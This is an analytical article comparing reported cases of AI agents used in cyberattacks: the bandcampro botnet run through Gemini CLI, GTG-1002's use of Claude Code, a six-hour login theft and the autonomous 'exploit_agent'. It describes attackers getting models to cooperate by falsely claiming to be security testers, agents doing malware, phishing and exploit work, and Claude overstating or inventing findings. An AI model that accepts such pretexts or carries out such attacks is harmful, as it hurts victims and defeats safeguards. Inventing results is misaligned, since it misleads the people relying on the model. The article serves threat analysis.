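A login that resists phishing would have helped the 29 website owners most. With a passkey or a physical security key, a correct password is not enough, because the login also needs a device the owner holds. Site owners can add a second login step to WordPress with a plugin, as Hive Pro advises. It also suggests watching for a few plausible guesses at each account instead of the thousands that older attacks produce. Locking an account after five wrong passwords would have stopped the operator's script from using the other 15 of its 20 guesses.

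None of this protects someone who types a seed phrase into a fake wallet. Genuine wallet programs have an import function, so Trend Micro goes too far in advising that legitimate platforms never ask people to import a wallet into a new app. A safer rule is to get wallet software only from its maker's own site, and never from a link in a Telegram channel.

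## How much of the work the AI did

According to the subtitle of Trend Micro's July report, the operator finished the server move "while doing just 11% of the work himself". That figure is his share of the text in the month of logs, and the researchers attribute the other 89% to the AI. They also credit the AI with 80% of the architectural design, all of the coding and running of commands, and 90% of the diagnosis and debugging. They counted 59 suggestions that it made without being asked.

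TrendAI has not published how it counted any of these figures. Help Net Security repeated the percentages without giving a method, but described the 11% as a share of text.

### A share of text is not a share of work

The operator began the server move with an instruction that was four words long in English, and it set off 2 hours 40 minutes of activity. Measured by word count, the operator contributed almost nothing to that activity, although none of it would have happened without the instruction.

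Agents also produce a lot of text because they explain their plans, write out code and report results, so their share would be large in almost any session. A programmer building an online shop with Gemini CLI might have a similar split. TrendAI has not published a comparison with other users' sessions, so the 89% doesn't show that this operator relied on the agent more than other people do.

It is also unclear which text TrendAI counted. The operator's share may include the 40 API keys they pasted in, which took no effort to write. The AI's share may include code, the model's reasoning and command output.

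The researchers also write that the AI produced "twelve times the actor's word count", but 89 to 11 is only about 8 to 1. TrendAI hasn't explained the difference. One of the figures may be a mistake, or they may measure different things. If the percentages count characters and the ratio counts words, both could be right, because Russian words tend to be longer than English ones and a long API key counts as a single word.

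The other percentages are even harder to interpret. To say that the AI did 80% of the design, someone has to list the design decisions and decide how much each one matters. TrendAI says the operator chose to abandon the old tunnels, and that choice shaped everything that followed. Naming a web address on the new server mattered much less. The percentages are round numbers, so the researchers probably estimated them instead of counting anything.

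The 100% figure for running commands is nearly guaranteed, because the logs cover only what passed through Gemini CLI. Even so, the operator had to shut down the old server personally on 23 March.

The AI's share of the debugging depends on whether noticing faults counts, since someone has to notice a fault before anyone can diagnose it. The operator, for instance, noticed that the Telegram system had posted all night.

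The July report mentions the 59 suggestions twice. In the conclusion, the researchers place all of them in the migration session "alone". In the summary at the top, the number follows a sentence about passwords and telephone fraud and comes with no time frame, so it reads like a total for the whole campaign. That total would average one suggestion every three or four sessions over 200 sessions, compared with one every 2.7 minutes if all 59 came during the 2 hours 40 minutes of the migration. The higher rate is possible, since chat models often end an answer with an offer to do more, but then many of the suggestions were probably routine. TrendAI describes only one of them, to use an idle bot, and doesn't say how many the operator accepted.

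In the published excerpts, the agent still does nearly all the technical work. But the percentages are less precise than they look, and they mix up three separate questions: who carried out the steps, who chose the goals, and what the operator could have done without AI.

### Who chose the goals

The logs are good evidence that Gemini carried out most of the steps. They are also fairly good evidence that the operator chose the goals, because the operator had to type them. Those goals were a new control server, the files on the clinic's computers, working API keys and a Telegram channel that ran automatically. TrendAI compares the operator to a product manager and the AI to an engineering team.

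Gemini had some influence over what happened next. It judged which files on a front-desk computer were "interesting", proposed a use for the idle bot and, according to the July report, recommended the psychological manipulation that the scam bot relied on. Each time, it was working towards something the operator had already asked for. TrendAI has published no example of Gemini picking a victim.

TrendAI has not explained how the infection reached the dental clinic, so it is less certain that the operator picked it. The operator may have targeted the clinic for its patient records, or may have spread malware widely and happened to infect it.

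### What the operator could have done alone

TrendAI's researchers call the operator "low-skilled" in Trend Micro's May report. That label supports their larger claim that criminals no longer need skill or experience. If the operator could have done the same work without Gemini, the case would mainly show that Gemini made it more convenient.

Some of the evidence fits the label. The operator passed off a commercial remote-access tool as a wallet instead of writing malware, took a break without checking that any bots had reconnected, and left the working files open to strangers. The operator also never typed a command into the control server, but this is weaker evidence because a skilled administrator with an agent may also stop typing commands.

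Other evidence suggests that not all of the skill came from the AI. The operator had run the Telegram channel for more than four years before using AI, which takes persistence and a feel for the audience, though not necessarily programming skill. The botnet also existed before the server move, and whoever set it up had some technical ability or had help.

The help may have been Gemini. The operator had been using AI since September 2025, and the logs begin only four days before the move, so an agent could have built the old server too. TrendAI doesn't say who built it or when. The dates on the old server's files might settle the question, but until someone publishes them, the old botnet is poor evidence either way.

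TrendAI estimates that an experienced developer could have written the code in a day. If that is right, using the AI saved the operator perhaps only a day of an expert's wages, plus the cost of later repairs. But an expert might have refused the job, stolen the botnet or talked to the police, and avoiding that risk may have been worth more to the operator than the wages.

The variety of the work is the better argument for a large effect. After the server move and the API keys, the same session continued for another nine hours. According to the May report, in about two hours that evening Gemini set up a tool for testing email, a program that gathered several Gmail accounts in one place, and an anonymous proxy on a rented machine in the Netherlands to hide where the operator's traffic came from. The operator then had Gemini catalogue the day's tools and spent six hours on the system that wrote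 the Telegram posts. None of these jobs is difficult for a specialist, but someone with little training would probably have got stuck on several, and even a competent programmer would have had trouble finishing so many in a day.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. The operator gained most in speed and in the number of projects one person could keep going. The gain in harm is doubtful, because older tools could have done much of the same work and the campaign's known income was modest. The evidence on depth, which presumably means how far an attacker gets into a target's systems, is mixed, because Gemini found a company's internal administration page but the attempt then failed.

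### Three larger attacks

Three other cases are useful for comparison. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a mass theft of logins that took less than six hours, and in November it described "exploit_agent", a system that attacked websites by itself.

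| Case | Actor | Targets | What people did | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandcampro botnet | One Russian-speaking criminal | A dental clinic, WordPress sites, Telegram subscribers | Gave instructions throughout and shut down the old server | Eight computers controlled, 29 sites broken into, at least one person's wallets emptied | TrendAI, May and July 2026 |
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies | Chose targets and approved the main steps | A handful of successful break-ins | Anthropic, November 2025 |
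| Six-hour theft | Suspected financially motivated attacker | Holders of logins at many outside services | Supplied a prompt and written agent instructions | Thousands of stolen logins | Google, September 2026 |
| exploit_agent | Probably Russian-speaking, otherwise unidentified | French media, entertainment and education websites | Set up the system; no role in each exploit | Stolen data on the server; number of victims not public | Google, November 2026 |

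#### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code to direct ordinary open-source hacking tools. They got Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Bandcampro told Gemini a similar lie six months later.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also decided when Claude could use stolen passwords to go further into a network and which data to take.

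This estimate has a better basis than TrendAI's, though Anthropic hasn't published its calculation either. Anthropic looked at the number and timing of requests. At its busiest, the system performed several operations a second, too fast for a person to have directed each one.

Anthropic also noticed that Claude read far more data than it wrote, and took this as a sign that the model was analysing stolen files instead of explaining things to a person. TrendAI treats the large amount of text Gemini wrote as a sign of how much work it did. By that measure, Claude would have seemed to do less as it worked more independently, which is a good reason not to measure a model's work by the amount of text it writes.

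Claude also made the attackers' job harder. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check the results. Gemini had a milder form of the same problem on 23 March, when it declared "VICTORY!" too early.

#### The theft in under six hours

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, investigated the login theft in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account, then used an AI coding chatbot with one prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run the whole campaign from there. According to Help Net Security, the agents managed the search for weak systems, fixed errors and changed internet addresses without manual help. The traffic looked more legitimate because it came from a real company's cloud.

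The six hours are a fairer measure than TrendAI's six minutes because they include planning and building as well as the attack. But they don't appear to include the original break-in, and it's unclear from Google's published account whether AI had any part in that. CyberInsider reports that Google saw nothing new in the hacking techniques and thought the AI's speed and independence were what mattered.

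Both attackers put their methods into text files and left the troubleshooting to an agent. Bandcampro's agent then waited for another request, while the other attacker's agents kept looking for victims.

#### exploit_agent

Google found exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed. When a software company publishes a security fix, the system compares the old and new code, works out what was wrong, writes an exploit and runs it against websites that may not have installed the fix. Attackers have always done this by hand. Information Age quotes Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, as saying that a patch is public as soon as it comes out but protects only those who have installed it.

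Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack with no human involved at any stage. Google's own wording, which Otto also quotes, covers only the discovery and exploitation of a flaw. The server also held scripts for steps after a break-in, such as exploring the victim's network and guessing passwords, but it is unclear whether a person or the AI ran them.

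Accounts also differ on what the system achieved. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not explicitly tie the stolen data on the server to an exploit the system had written. But Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that the attacker had automated the process all the way to gaining unauthorised access to organisations. Vanderlee has seen the evidence, so the system probably broke into some sites. Google hasn't said how many, or how serious the thefts were.

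In September, Google had written that it had not yet seen criminals use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Ten weeks later it reported this one, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, Google still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be three to six months away. So exploit_agent was the first known system to automate one part of an attack, using flaws that software makers had already fixed.

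Google infers from comments in the code that the operator speaks Russian. One comment describes the project as a "pilot". As with bandcampro, the language doesn't establish the operator's nationality, and no public evidence connects the two operators.

### How the cases compare

AI carried out most of the technical steps in all four cases. The bandcampro case was the least automated, because the operator kept returning with new requests. GTG-1002's operators mainly gave approval at important moments, and exploit_agent did not need approval for each attack. If "autonomous" means that a system continues without a person, the word fits the bandcampro case badly.

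People set the purpose in every case. Even exploit_agent had an operator who built or installed it, supplied access to the models and apparently preferred French websites. The system may have found the individual weak sites by itself, but the focus on French education did not originate with it.

The cases differ most in what the attackers could have done without AI, which is also what we have the least evidence about. GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group and presumably could have broken into some of the same organisations by hand, with more people and time. The attacker in the six-hour case had already got into a company's cloud, which may have taken skill or only a stolen password. Whoever assembled exploit_agent probably knows a lot about software flaws, though an AI may have written much of the system.

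Bandcampro seems to have been the least skilled of the four and had some of the smallest results, which would fit the view that AI multiplies the abilities an attacker already has. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, makes a related point in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. He says attackers mostly target known, unfixed problems, with much greater speed and scale.

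Anthropic disagrees about skill, arguing in its September report that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. Its examples include an activist with stolen API keys and several criminals working for money, who kept up campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one campaign, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. If Anthropic is right, an agent could make up for any lack of skill on bandcampro's part by doing technical work such as repairing a server, and the poor results may have had more to do with bad plans, such as selling a cryptocurrency token nobody wanted to buy.

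### Placing the case on Anthropic's risk scale

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, tried to measure this more systematically. They gave a risk score out of 100 to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker, including how clear their intent is and how skilled they seem. Another 35 depend on how far the model could enable the harm and which product the attacker used. The last 30 depend on actual or possible damage.

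GTG-1002 scored 100. It stood out because of how its operators had Claude link techniques together and act on live systems. The number of techniques doesn't explain the score, since GTG-1002 used 30 and some low-risk accounts used more.

Nobody outside Anthropic could calculate a score for bandcampro, since the method uses the company's own classifiers and investigators' judgements. The case would probably fall somewhere in the middle, far below GTG-1002. The operator's intent was plain, and agents such as Gemini CLI are the kind of product that scores highest. The operator also used the AI on computers that were already infected, which was less common in Anthropic's sample than using it to write malware beforehand. But the malware was simple and the damage limited, and TrendAI doesn't report that Gemini moved from one computer to another inside the clinic's network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts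 used Claude to do that inside a victim's network, and they averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts.

Guru and colleagues also found that skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This seems to support Anthropic's claim that unskilled attackers can now do serious harm. But Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so it could have underrated experts who write short, lazy requests or overrated beginners who copy an expert's prompts. TrendAI's "low-skilled" label may have the same weakness if the researchers based it mainly on what the operator typed.

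The score also doesn't measure what an attacker could have done without AI. It gives points for the harm a model could enable, even if the person could have caused the same harm with a program from ten years ago. To measure the difference AI makes, researchers would have to give similar tasks to people of similar skill, some with an agent and some without, on test computers. The logs of a real crime can't replace such an experiment, because they only show what the operator did with the agent.

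### Who reports these attacks

All four accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Trend Micro and Google sell security products, and Hultquist's conclusion that defenders will need their own AI agents is also good for Google's business. Anthropic ends its account of GTG-1002 by recommending AI for defence and mentions that its own investigators used Claude. An AI company may also want to show that it catches abuse, and a report that its model can do a hacking team's work is in a way an advertisement for the model, even if the company doesn't welcome the publicity.

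The accounts may still be accurate. Anthropic had little to gain by reporting that Claude made up findings, and TrendAI acknowledged that the operator earned little. But each company decided what to count, and outsiders can't check the results. Anthropic also sees only what attackers do with Claude, so it could miss work they did by hand or with another model.

The cases are not a representative sample of attacks either. Bandcampro and the operator of exploit_agent were discovered because they left files or a server exposed, so more careful attackers may be missing. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable it has found, not typical misuse, and Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail.

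Companies' published case studies probably leave out many failures. They would rarely include a beginner who asked an agent to build a botnet, hit an error the agent couldn't fix and gave up. Without a count of such attempts, we can't tell from four partly successful attacks how often an agent turns an unskilled person into an effective criminal.
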